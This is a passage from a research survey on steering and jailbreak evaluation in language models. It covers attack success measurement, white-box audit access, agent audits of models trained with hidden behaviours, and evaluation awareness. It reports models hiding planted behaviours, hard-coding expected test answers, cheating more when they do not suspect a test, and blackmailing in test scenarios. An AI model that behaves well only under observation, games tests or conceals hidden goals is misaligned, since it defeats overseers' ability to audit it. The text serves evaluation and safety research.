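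| Constant push | Reply text only | 0.792 | 0.757 |

The best method beat prompting on both models, but its answers were less relevant to the request, especially on the smaller model. There, relevance fell from 1.760 to 1.427 out of 2, while the concept score rose from 0.719 to 1.064. On the larger model, relevance fell only from 1.858 to 1.743. Fluency hardly changed on either model. A more forceful prompt might also have raised the concept score while lowering relevance.

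Comparing the two training targets gives better evidence on whether staying in distribution matters than comparing steering with prompting, because the edits have the same form and are trained on the same examples. On Gemma 2 9B, matching the prompted activations scored better in all four designs that Heyman and Vandeputte tested, including two that steer at only one layer. On Gemma 2 2B, it scored better in only one of the four.

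Training on activations usually did worse than training on the reply text for formatting instructions, such as writing everything in lower case. With a varying push at all layers, Phi-3 mini followed 48.8% of these instructions after training on activations and 69.0% after training on the reply text, compared with 72.5% when prompted. For several of the instructions, the push trained on activations had barely learned to reproduce the prompt's shift. Copying a prompted state seems to help only if the edit is flexible enough to get close to that state.

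Even where training to match prompted activations helps, the reason may be that they provide more to learn from, rather than that matching them keeps activations in distribution. Prompted activations provide thousands of numbers at each token, while the reply text provides only the next token. Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the distance to the prompted activations, not to natural activations in general. Luo and colleagues' generator, which moves steered activations back towards natural ones, provides more direct evidence that staying in distribution matters, but only for fluency.

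### The missing experiment

Discreteness alone doesn't make an edit effective, since most of the foreign sentences did little in the blackmail scenario. An edit doesn't need to be discrete to work, either. When vector edits were trained to copy a prompt, they controlled personality traits about as well as the prompt did. The layers above an edit receive only activations, and nothing in an activation records whether it came from a token. Discreteness can therefore affect the next token only by limiting which activations an edit can produce.

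Staying in distribution has more support as a cause, but it isn't necessary, because models can reply coherently to very improbable gibberish. Selection also complicates the comparison, because an optimiser chose the gibberish for its effect on the output, as it does in an embedding-space attack, while a difference-of-means vector isn't selected this way. We also can't infer from a string's high perplexity how far its activations are from natural ones, and none of these studies measured that distance.

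To isolate the effect of distance from the distribution, researchers would need to hold the content and the amount of optimisation fixed. With text, they could take resampled sentences that changed the model's decision and reword each one several times, keeping its specific objection but making the wording less and less probable under the model. If the effect weakened as probability fell, natural wording would matter. With vectors, they could compare edits of the same length and the same strength along the concept direction, some ending close to natural activations and others far away.

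A test of discreteness would have to compare strings and vector edits whose activations are equally strong along the concept direction and equally far from natural activations. If the strings and the edits still had different effects, the later layers would have to be responding to something the distance measure leaves out.

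## What should an attack evaluation measure and report?

The gap between vectors and text can lead red teamers to overestimate or underestimate a model's robustness. They may conclude that a model is robust because a text attack failed, when the optimiser only missed a string that works. They may also assume that users could cause a behaviour by typing because an attack on the model's internals produced it.

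### When a text attack fails

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested text attacks on problems they knew had a solution. They put up to a million token sequences in front of a short piece of text and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. For example, the model almost always outputs "Obama" after "Barack", but it may output a closing bracket if an opening bracket comes before the name. They used rare continuations like this as targets. Brute force had already found a sequence that produced each target, so a reliable attack would have succeeded every time.

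GBDA, which uses a relaxation, succeeded in 3.1% of cases, and ARCA, which searches over real tokens, succeeded in 11.1%. With ten times as many tokens, GBDA succeeded in 9.5% of cases and ARCA in 30.6%.

A failure by an attack this weak is hardly evidence of anything. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a working string exists, then runs an attack that finds existing strings 11% of the time. If it fails, the chance is still

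0.5 × 0.89 / (0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

If the attack found a working string 95% of the time when one existed, a failure would lower the chance that one exists to about 5%. Evaluators therefore need to know how often an attack succeeds when success is possible, which they can measure using tests with a known solution.

The same two attacks made the chat model Vicuna produce chosen toxic words in at most 8% of cases. Optimised images succeeded every time on several vision models built on similar language models. An image reaches the language model as continuous vectors, so an image attack resembles an embedding-space attack. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also work, and GCG, which came out later that year, worked on Vicuna.

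Reported robustness depends on how hard the testers try. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attackers who adapted to each one. Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They still consider gradient-based text attacks unreliable and recommend methods that search over text directly.

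### When an internal attack succeeds

An internal attack can succeed by putting the model in a state that no prompt reproduces, as Mishra and colleagues proved for steering. Steering worked on their latently trained Llama, but a text attack did not. The steering result matters to anyone who can download the model, but we can't infer from it what someone limited to a chat window could do.

An internal attack can be too strong to be useful for comparing models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tests several defences with embedding-space attacks and reports that unrestricted attacks essentially always succeeded against all of them. To make differences between the defences measurable, the paper restricts the attack to changing only some of the numbers in each embedding, for instance 112 of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Limiting how far the attack could move each embedding would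 have made little difference, because the successful attacks had barely changed the embeddings' length or direction.

### What counts as a success

Schwinn et al. and Mishra et al. counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply was nonsense. This criterion is a particular problem for off-manifold edits, which can break a model's coherence and its refusals at the same time.

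Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a stricter test. It has 313 harmful requests, chosen so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. A judge model decides whether the reply refuses, then marks how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both marks to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

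If a reply doesn't refuse and is rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, its score is (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. Gibberish gets the lowest rating for both, so it scores 0, the same as a refusal.

To check the judge, five people rated 1,361 replies to a subset of the requests. The table shows how much each scoring method overstated success on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well it reproduced the human ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

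| Scoring method | Average overstatement | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 0.484 | −0.394 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.846 |

Searching for refusal phrases nearly always overstated the attacks' success, and it also tended to rank worse attacks above better ones. Under the rubric reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge should give the higher score when in doubt, but this caused almost no overall bias.

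Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks make models less capable as well as more likely to comply. They applied 37 attacks to harmful requests sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers such requests even without an attack, so differences in score had to come from the quality of its answers. They also applied the attacks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers.

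Better judges still make mistakes, and false positives matter most when real successes are rare. If an attack works on 5% of requests, and the judge recognises every success but counts 10% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 14.5%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusions, and recommends testing judges on more than one dataset. StrongREJECT performed well on both datasets in that comparison.

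### The jailbreak tax

A judge model may not reliably distinguish a correct answer from one that is only convincing. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They prompted or trained Llama models to refuse questions about maths or biology, then used eight attacks to get answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals. They compared accuracy with a baseline set reworded to mention unicorns and other harmless oddities, so strange wording alone couldn't explain a drop.

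The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the model's normal accuracy that an attack destroys, counting only the questions that the model answers:

(normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. The rewriting attack PAIR reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, to about 8%. Some of that loss may occur because the rewriting drops information needed to solve the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy, even though two of the attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time. Fine-tuning and prompts with many examples usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Across the eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between success rate and the share of accuracy lost, which they call the tax.

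A success rate therefore needs to be multiplied by the share of answers that are usable. Suppose two attacks each try 100 requests.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 90 | 50 |
| Share of answers that are usable | 30% | 80% |
| Usable answers | 27 | 40 |

Attack A has the higher success rate, but attack B is more useful because it yields 40% usable answers, compared with 27% for A. B's advantage is larger for an attacker who can't tell good answers from bad ones, because A also produces 63 unusable answers and B only 10.

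Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy less in stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 attacks on five biology benchmarks and kept the best result from ten ways of asking each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with the most thinking time lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had not found that larger Llama models lost less accuracy. The attacks may explain the difference, since many attacks in the Claude tests disguised the request, and weaker models often failed to understand it.

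Across all the Claude models, the loss averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on one that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

Neither study tested steering or embedding-space attacks. Nguyen and colleagues' results on Gemma suggest that steering past refusals can also reduce accuracy. *TamperBench* (2026) shows how to test this properly, because it measures both harmfulness and general ability after someone has tampered with a model.

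### Can internal attacks predict text attacks?

Nobody can try every string, so text attacks give only a lower bound on the worst behavior a user could elicit from a model. Che and colleagues borrow the safety engineering principle of testing a structure under more stress than it will meet in use. For a language model, this means giving the tester more power than any user has.

In tests on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to unlearn biology knowledge, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five text attacks on 64 versions. A private attack from the UK AI Security Institute was a harder test, because the researchers who ran the other attacks had no access to it. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 versions.

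For six of the eight unlearning methods, one fine-tuning step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model the answers instead of revealing them, but this was far too little training to teach the hazardous material, so much of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

These results are the strongest reason to keep off-manifold and other internal tests. If even fine-tuning recovers little, text attacks will probably recover little too. This pattern in the data isn't guaranteed to hold, though. On Llama 3 8B before any unlearning, the best text attack reached 75% accuracy and the best internal attack 71%.

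The internal result can also be far too pessimistic. Che and colleagues compared the best version from each unlearning method and found that internal attacks reached accuracies 7 to 40 points higher than text attacks did. The 7-point gap came from a method that had badly damaged the model's general ability.

Internal attacks can help predict the worst text-attack result even when they don't bound it. Che and colleagues predicted this result for each version from the results of four other attacks. The predictions correlated with the true results at 0.77 when all four were text attacks, and at 0.83 when internal attacks were allowed among the four. The text attacks mostly succeeded and failed on the same versions, so another text attack added little information. The predictions may not hold for other tasks, because success on one set of biology questions was only weakly related to performance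 on another.

A much faster test can sometimes rank models about as well as a full set of attacks. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, ran six text attacks on 33 small open models, which took 1,731 seconds per request. An embedding-space attack took about five seconds, and sending the plain request took one. Across six model families, the success rate of plain requests ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full set of attacks (rank correlation 0.94). The embedding-space attack ranked them less accurately but gave a better linear fit to the full set's success rates. With fewer than 50 requests, it ranked models better than plain requests did, because a robust model may refuse every plain request in a small sample.

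### What access allows

Evaluators can run internal tests only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need this access. An auditor who can only send text has to guess which of a vast number of inputs might make the model fail, and will easily miss rare failures. The auditor also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions could correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

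White-box access lets auditors search with gradients, study the model's internal mechanisms and use fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the case for keeping black-box tests as the minimum. These tests show how the system behaves in practice, whereas an internal edit creates conditions that users may never encounter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that deeper access is also a security risk, because evaluators who see activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. It suggests keeping the model on the developer's servers or running the tests on site.

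A single access label can be misleading because finding an attack may need more access than using it. For example, finding a GCG suffix requires gradients, but anyone who can prompt the model can use it.

| Attack | Access needed to find it | Access needed to use it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | Black-box | Black-box | Any user |
| GCG suffix | White-box | Black-box | Any user who has the string |
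| Free embedding or steering vector | White-box | White-box | Anyone who has the weights |

The last column assumes that the tested system matches the one in use, including its system prompt and filters.

### What a report should state

Besides both kinds of access, a report should include the number of attempts made on each request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates compare different quantities. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. But if the attack always works on 5% of requests and never on the rest, the success rate after 20 attempts is still 5%. Readers can't convert between the single-attempt and 20-attempt rates without the results for each request.

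An attack's success rate also depends on its settings, so Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, recommend reporting how much the rate varies over as many settings as the budget allows. Publishing some details could help attackers. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers testing for chemical and biological risks should list the methods they used to draw out a model's abilities, but may withhold sensitive details if they share them with an outside body such as a government institute.

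An attack evaluation should measure compute in a common unit. In Che and colleagues' tests, the embedding-space attack used 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while GCG used 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and at most 50 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, and a pass over a long text takes more than one over a short text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) therefore counts total arithmetic operations.

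The same threat model scores an input's naturalness by how well its pairs of neighbouring tokens match ordinary text, and sets a limit that 99.9% of ordinary prompts pass. For a vector edit, the equivalent is to report how far the edited activations are from natural ones, which distance measure was used, and which sample of natural activations served as the reference.

An evaluation should report output quality separately because naturalness doesn't predict it well. Zhu and colleagues controlled for attack length and found no clear extra loss of accuracy from inputs with higher perplexity. Reporting the share of replies that don't refuse, the share that are usable and the product of the two would show whether an attack unlocked the model's abilities or damaged them.

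A report should state whether each result is a bound or an estimate. If people have confirmed the successes, a text attack's success rate is a lower bound on what attackers could achieve on the requests tested, under the stated conditions. For other requests of the same kind, it is an estimate with a margin of error, which Souly and colleagues put at up to 0.046 for 313 requests at 90% confidence. An internal attack gives an upper bound on text attacks only if its edits can do everything a string can and the optimiser has found the best edit. Fine-tuning results don't meet these conditions, so they are only estimates of that upper bound, though more often too high than too low. For the unlearned model that reached 28% accuracy under text attacks and 66% under internal ones, the highest accuracy users could reach is at least 28% and probably no more than 66%.

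## Can safety methods rely on steering?

Auditors and developers also steer models for safety. An auditor may push a model towards honesty so that it reveals something it has learned to hide. A tester may suppress a model's awareness that it is in a test, and a developer may leave a steering vector on in a product. An attacker can try many edits and keep the one that works, but a safety team often doesn't know the right answer in advance, so it has to be able to trust what the steered model does.

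### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared text and vector tools for auditing. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. Half the versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from invented documents describing it. All of them then learned not to confess, half by imitating evasive replies and half through KTO, a training method that also penalises confessions.

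The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the audited model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if a judge model found any of them correct. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

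| Extra tool | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None (basic chat) | 35.5 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

The three best tools use only text. Text completion has the model continue a piece of raw text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the first words of its reply. In their basic form, these tools did no better than chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. They helped once Sheshadri and colleagues added scaffolding, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

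All three tools put a chat model in situations that are rare in normal use, which can help in an audit. One model's hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the auditing agent tested how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model, but rarely found it using basic chat. None of the white-box tools helped.

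The five white-box tools did help in some other cases, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and then from evasive replies. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Honesty steering was the worst of the five and hurt results in every case.

### Why useful tools didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned the tools in simpler tests, where a judge model checked whether a tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in those tests often failed to help the agent.

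One reason is that the agent used them poorly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. With prefilling, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. It couldn't easily ignore them, because the steering tool replaced ordinary chat and returned both a normal and a steered reply to every message. But this design can't be the whole problem, because the same tool beat basic chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours with a second steering vector, made from reply openings that tend to draw out confessions.

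Even with good evidence, the agent had to think of the right hypothesis. One model secretly wrote code that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found active features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow this gap between evidence and hypothesis.

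The false confessions were coherent, as Sheshadri and colleagues had chosen a moderate steering strength because higher strengths made the text worse, although they revealed more in the simpler tests. At the moderate strength, a steered model can make a fluent but false confession, much as steering for sentiment led models to invent facts in their summaries. A steered model's statements about itself therefore aren't reliable just because they are coherent.

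### A better honesty vector

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tried their own honesty steering on the same task. The agent's success rate was 0.83 to 0.91 on the two groups of models trained on documents. They compare this with 0.35 to 0.39 for the original honesty steering and 0.42 to 0.44 without steering.

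The gap may be even larger than they report, because the comparison probably uses older results from *AuditBench*. Sheshadri and colleagues reran all their experiments after finding a fault in the KTO training data. For one of the two groups, *AuditBench* now reports 40.2% for basic chat and 11 points less for honesty steering.

Herbster and colleagues changed several things at once.

| | Original honesty steering | New honesty steering |
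|---|---|---|
| Examples | One pair of conversations, with an honest and a deceptive final reply | 50 scenarios in which a user asks the model about its own past failure |
| Where the vector comes from | Each audited model | The ordinary model, before it learned a hidden behaviour |
| Activations compared | Last token | Average over the whole reply |
| Layer (of 80) | 40 | 26 |
| Tokens steered | All | Only those on the dishonest side of a boundary |

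The last change is a form of token-level steering. Let ρ be how far an activation lies along the honesty direction, and m the boundary that best separates honest replies from dishonest ones. The method leaves a token alone if ρ is at least m. Otherwise, one version moves ρ to a fixed target s. The other reflects it across the boundary, changing it by

2α(m − ρ),

where α sets the strength. The table uses m = 0, s = 4 and α = 1, and compares both versions with a uniform push of 4.

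| ρ before steering | Uniform push | Fixed target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The uniform push moves the third token the farthest along the honesty direction, although that token needed no correction. Reflection moves each token in proportion to how dishonest it looks.

Selective steering can still be strong. For honesty, the fixed target that worked best was 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply, though this is less extreme than it sounds because averages over whole replies vary less than single tokens do. Uniform steering left activations about three times as far along the honesty direction as the selective methods did.

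### Does coherence explain the gain?

Better coherence probably doesn't explain why the audits succeeded. In single-turn honesty tests, the coherence score was 89 out of 100 with both uniform steering and reflection, and 87 with the fixed target. The new vector also worked well without the selective rule. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, uniform steering raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 77.1%, compared with 81.2% for the fixed target and 75.5% for reflection.

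General damage to the model doesn't explain the difference well either. Honesty steering with the fixed target lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 16 points, slightly more than uniform steering did. The fixed-target version still succeeded in the audits.

The examples seem a more likely cause. They show a model admitting or hiding its own misconduct, which is close to what an auditor wants to find out, while the original pair showed honesty in general. Herbster and colleagues credit both the examples and the selective rule, but they don't report uniform steering with the new vector on *AuditBench*. That result, along with one for the old vector under the selective rule, would help separate the effect of the examples from that of the rule.

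The gain also needs testing on the other half of the models, which were trained on conversations. These models are harder to audit, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that help with document-trained models often don't help with them. There is no clear evidence yet that steering works better than text-based tools. On the same two document-trained groups, the agent with scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs.

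Training a model to have a hidden behaviour can also damage it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked for planted quirks in 19 small models using the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into likely next tokens. The quirks showed up more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool's score may therefore depend partly on how carefully the test models were trained. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their own models, which had kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions but sometimes made up facts or went off topic.

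### Testing a model that suspects a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it has detected the test. Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to detect tests often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, a judge model using readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal activity concluded that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

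In 2025, Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by steering the model, as *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts. The researchers used autoencoder features related to testing, and vectors from contrasting pairs of statements, such as that a scenario is real or fictional. The model then mentioned being in a test less often, and its rate of misaligned replies sometimes rose.

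Later system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, describe similar tests. According to the commentary *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, misaligned behaviour increased when researchers suppressed test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, especially cooperation with human misuse and harmful system prompts. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, steering again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*.

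This pattern has two possible explanations. The model may help with misuse more readily when it treats a prompt as real use rather than a test. Or steering may weaken its refusals directly, whether or not it treats the prompt as a test. The second possibility would also explain why cooperation with misuse rose while deception hardly changed.

Across six steering conditions reported in the summary, more test awareness generally went with more misaligned behaviour. This doesn't easily fit the first explanation, because we would expect the opposite if awareness were holding misbehaviour back. But six conditions are too few to settle this, and the vectors may differ in more than their effect on awareness.

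*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports tests that steered open reasoning models towards or away from test awareness. Awareness significantly affected how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models. For the newest Claude models, cheema argues that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of awareness's effect on behaviour.

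### What random vectors can rule out

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by repeating the test with random vectors of the same length at the same layers. A random vector has nothing to do with test awareness, so any change it causes must come from the disturbance itself. The effect of this disturbance can be large. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors weakened refusals.

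Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests without steering and in 10% when a vector suppresses its awareness. If random vectors raise the rate to 7% on average, at most 3 points of the 8-point increase are specific to the awareness vector. One random vector isn't enough for this comparison, because random vectors differ in their effects. With 19 random vectors, an awareness vector that was no different from them would have a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect.

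However, vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. Azizi and colleagues found that a few sharp directions cause much of the trouble in steering. A random vector mostly misses them, because 15 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions hold on average only 15/4,096 ≈ 0.37% of its squared length. If, as before, the curvature is 100 in those directions and 1 elsewhere, a random vector has an overall curvature of about 1.4, compared with about 3.6 for a steering vector with 2.6% of its squared length there. A random control would therefore underestimate the disturbance. A better control would be a random vector that lowers coherence by as much as the awareness vector does.

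Another option is to build control vectors the same way as the awareness vector, but from contrasts about unrelated subjects. Researchers who repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, did this in a test where the model could resort to blackmail, and found that unrelated vectors may change the blackmail rate as much as awareness vectors do. gentic.news correctly concludes that such vectors can't serve as a neutral baseline. They are still necessary, because without them the researchers could easily have attributed the whole change to test awareness.

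A more direct check uses a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when it seemed to be in a test. Steering against test awareness made it behave in tests as it did in deployment. They took the steering vector from the model before this training, so the method doesn't depend on knowing what the training changed. The experiment shows that awareness steering can work as intended on a harmless habit, but not whether reduced test awareness is also the cause when steering changes a model's willingness to blackmail someone.

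### Changing awareness with text

Testers can also change a model's awareness through the prompt, without steering its activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference with Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

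The comparison shows that Fable 5.2 responds to being told about a test. It can't show what the model does when it suspects nothing, because the model may already have been suspicious without the extra line. The model may also have taken the line as a hint to behave well.

Removing text from the prompt may be more useful than steering for reducing evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in open-weight models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Deleting system-prompt instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated a model's awareness, even in capable models. Testers need to check that the shorter prompt doesn't also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to awareness.

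### Steering only where it is needed

Users of a deployed product can't simply tell the model to ignore steering. But steering runs on every ordinary request, and steering strong enough to prevent rare bad behaviour may make the model's other answers worse.

*Conditional steering* applies the vector only to some inputs. One such method, CAST, compares the activation with stored directions for the unwanted kind of request and steers only if the similarity passes a threshold. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead adjust the strength continuously for every token and layer. A small classifier gives each activation h a gate value g between 0 and 1, and the method replaces h with

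(1 − g)·h + g·T(h),

where T is any steering method. If T adds a push of length 4, a token with g = 0.05 moves by 0.2, and one with g = 0.9 moves by 3.6.

To reduce toxicity, they train the gate on examples of toxic text and on a control set that steering should leave alone. Individual tokens have no toxicity labels, so they average the activations over each text. They report that the gate reduces toxicity with less harm to general performance than steering everything, and that it outperforms CAST and two other adaptive methods. The extra computation per token is tiny.

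One possible weakness of the gates is that they are trained on ordinary activations, but in use, those in later layers receive activations that steering has already changed. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that this is mostly harmless, because an activation that has moved away from the toxic examples gets a lower gate value and less steering. Their results also include this effect. A gate could still give the wrong value for an activation far from its training data.

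The selective honesty steering from the audits shows how a gate that is too broad can cause problems. Herbster and colleagues also tested it as a defence, on a Llama 3.3 70B model whose system prompt told it to be dishonest or dismissive. They measured its effect on MMLU separately. All scores are out of 100.

| Steering | Honesty | MMLU | Compassion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
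| Uniform | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Fixed target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Reflection | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Reflection preserved the most knowledge but had the weakest effect on both traits. The fixed target reduced knowledge so much under honesty steering because many activations from ordinary exam questions fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, and steering moved them a long way unnecessarily.

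In a version of the game Among Us, where hidden impostors lie to the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty with the fixed target raised the other players' win rate from about 49% to 95%. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because their selective methods cause no measurable loss of ability. But the fixed target had lowered MMLU scores by 16 points, so some of the impostors may just have played worse. Reflection, which does much less damage, still raised the win rate to about 80%.

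### When steering makes a model less safe

A steering vector can also cause unwanted behaviour. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Cao and colleagues tested whether steering can cause this without changing the model's weights. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, measured the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompts, and added three times this difference to the original models' activations.

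The table shows the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that got a harmful answer with a coherence score above 50 out of 100.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning on all four models. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is the more serious risk, but the comparison is uneven because the steering vector was three times as long as the average change from fine-tuning. When they varied the strength on Qwen3.5 27B, adding the difference at its natural size produced harmful answers at a rate of only 0.32%. The rate rose to 37.4% at 2.5 times that size, then fell to zero at 5 times. The zero doesn't mean that the model had become safe again,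 because only 4 of 313 replies at that strength were coherent enough to count.

Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable increase in harmful answers, so the increase doesn't seem to come from just any disturbance of this kind. But StrongREJECT consists of direct harmful requests, so the results mainly show that steering weakened refusals. Earlier work on emergent misalignment found a wider change, in which a model may become hostile or power-seeking in open conversation while still refusing many direct requests. Testing whether vectors from models fine-tuned on insecure code also produce that change would require open-ended questions.

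Few developers would deploy a vector made from insecure code, so other studies that Cao and colleagues review are more worrying for ordinary products. Xiong and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded more often on models steered to refuse fewer harmless requests or to answer in a fixed format such as JSON. Cao and colleagues recommend testing the model with its steering switched on, because safety tests of the unsteered model would miss this effect.

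Steering can also partly reverse misalignment caused by fine-tuning. When Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Their honesty vector, taken from the original model, lowered the rate to 24.2% with the fixed target and 20.8% with reflection.

Some safeguards are meant to make a model worse. In June 2026, Anthropic announced one that would make Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop frontier AI models, using methods that included modified prompts and steering vectors. Users would not have known when it was active. Anthropic withdrew the hidden version within 48 hours after strong criticism, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to a weaker model, so users know they aren't getting Fable 5's best answer.
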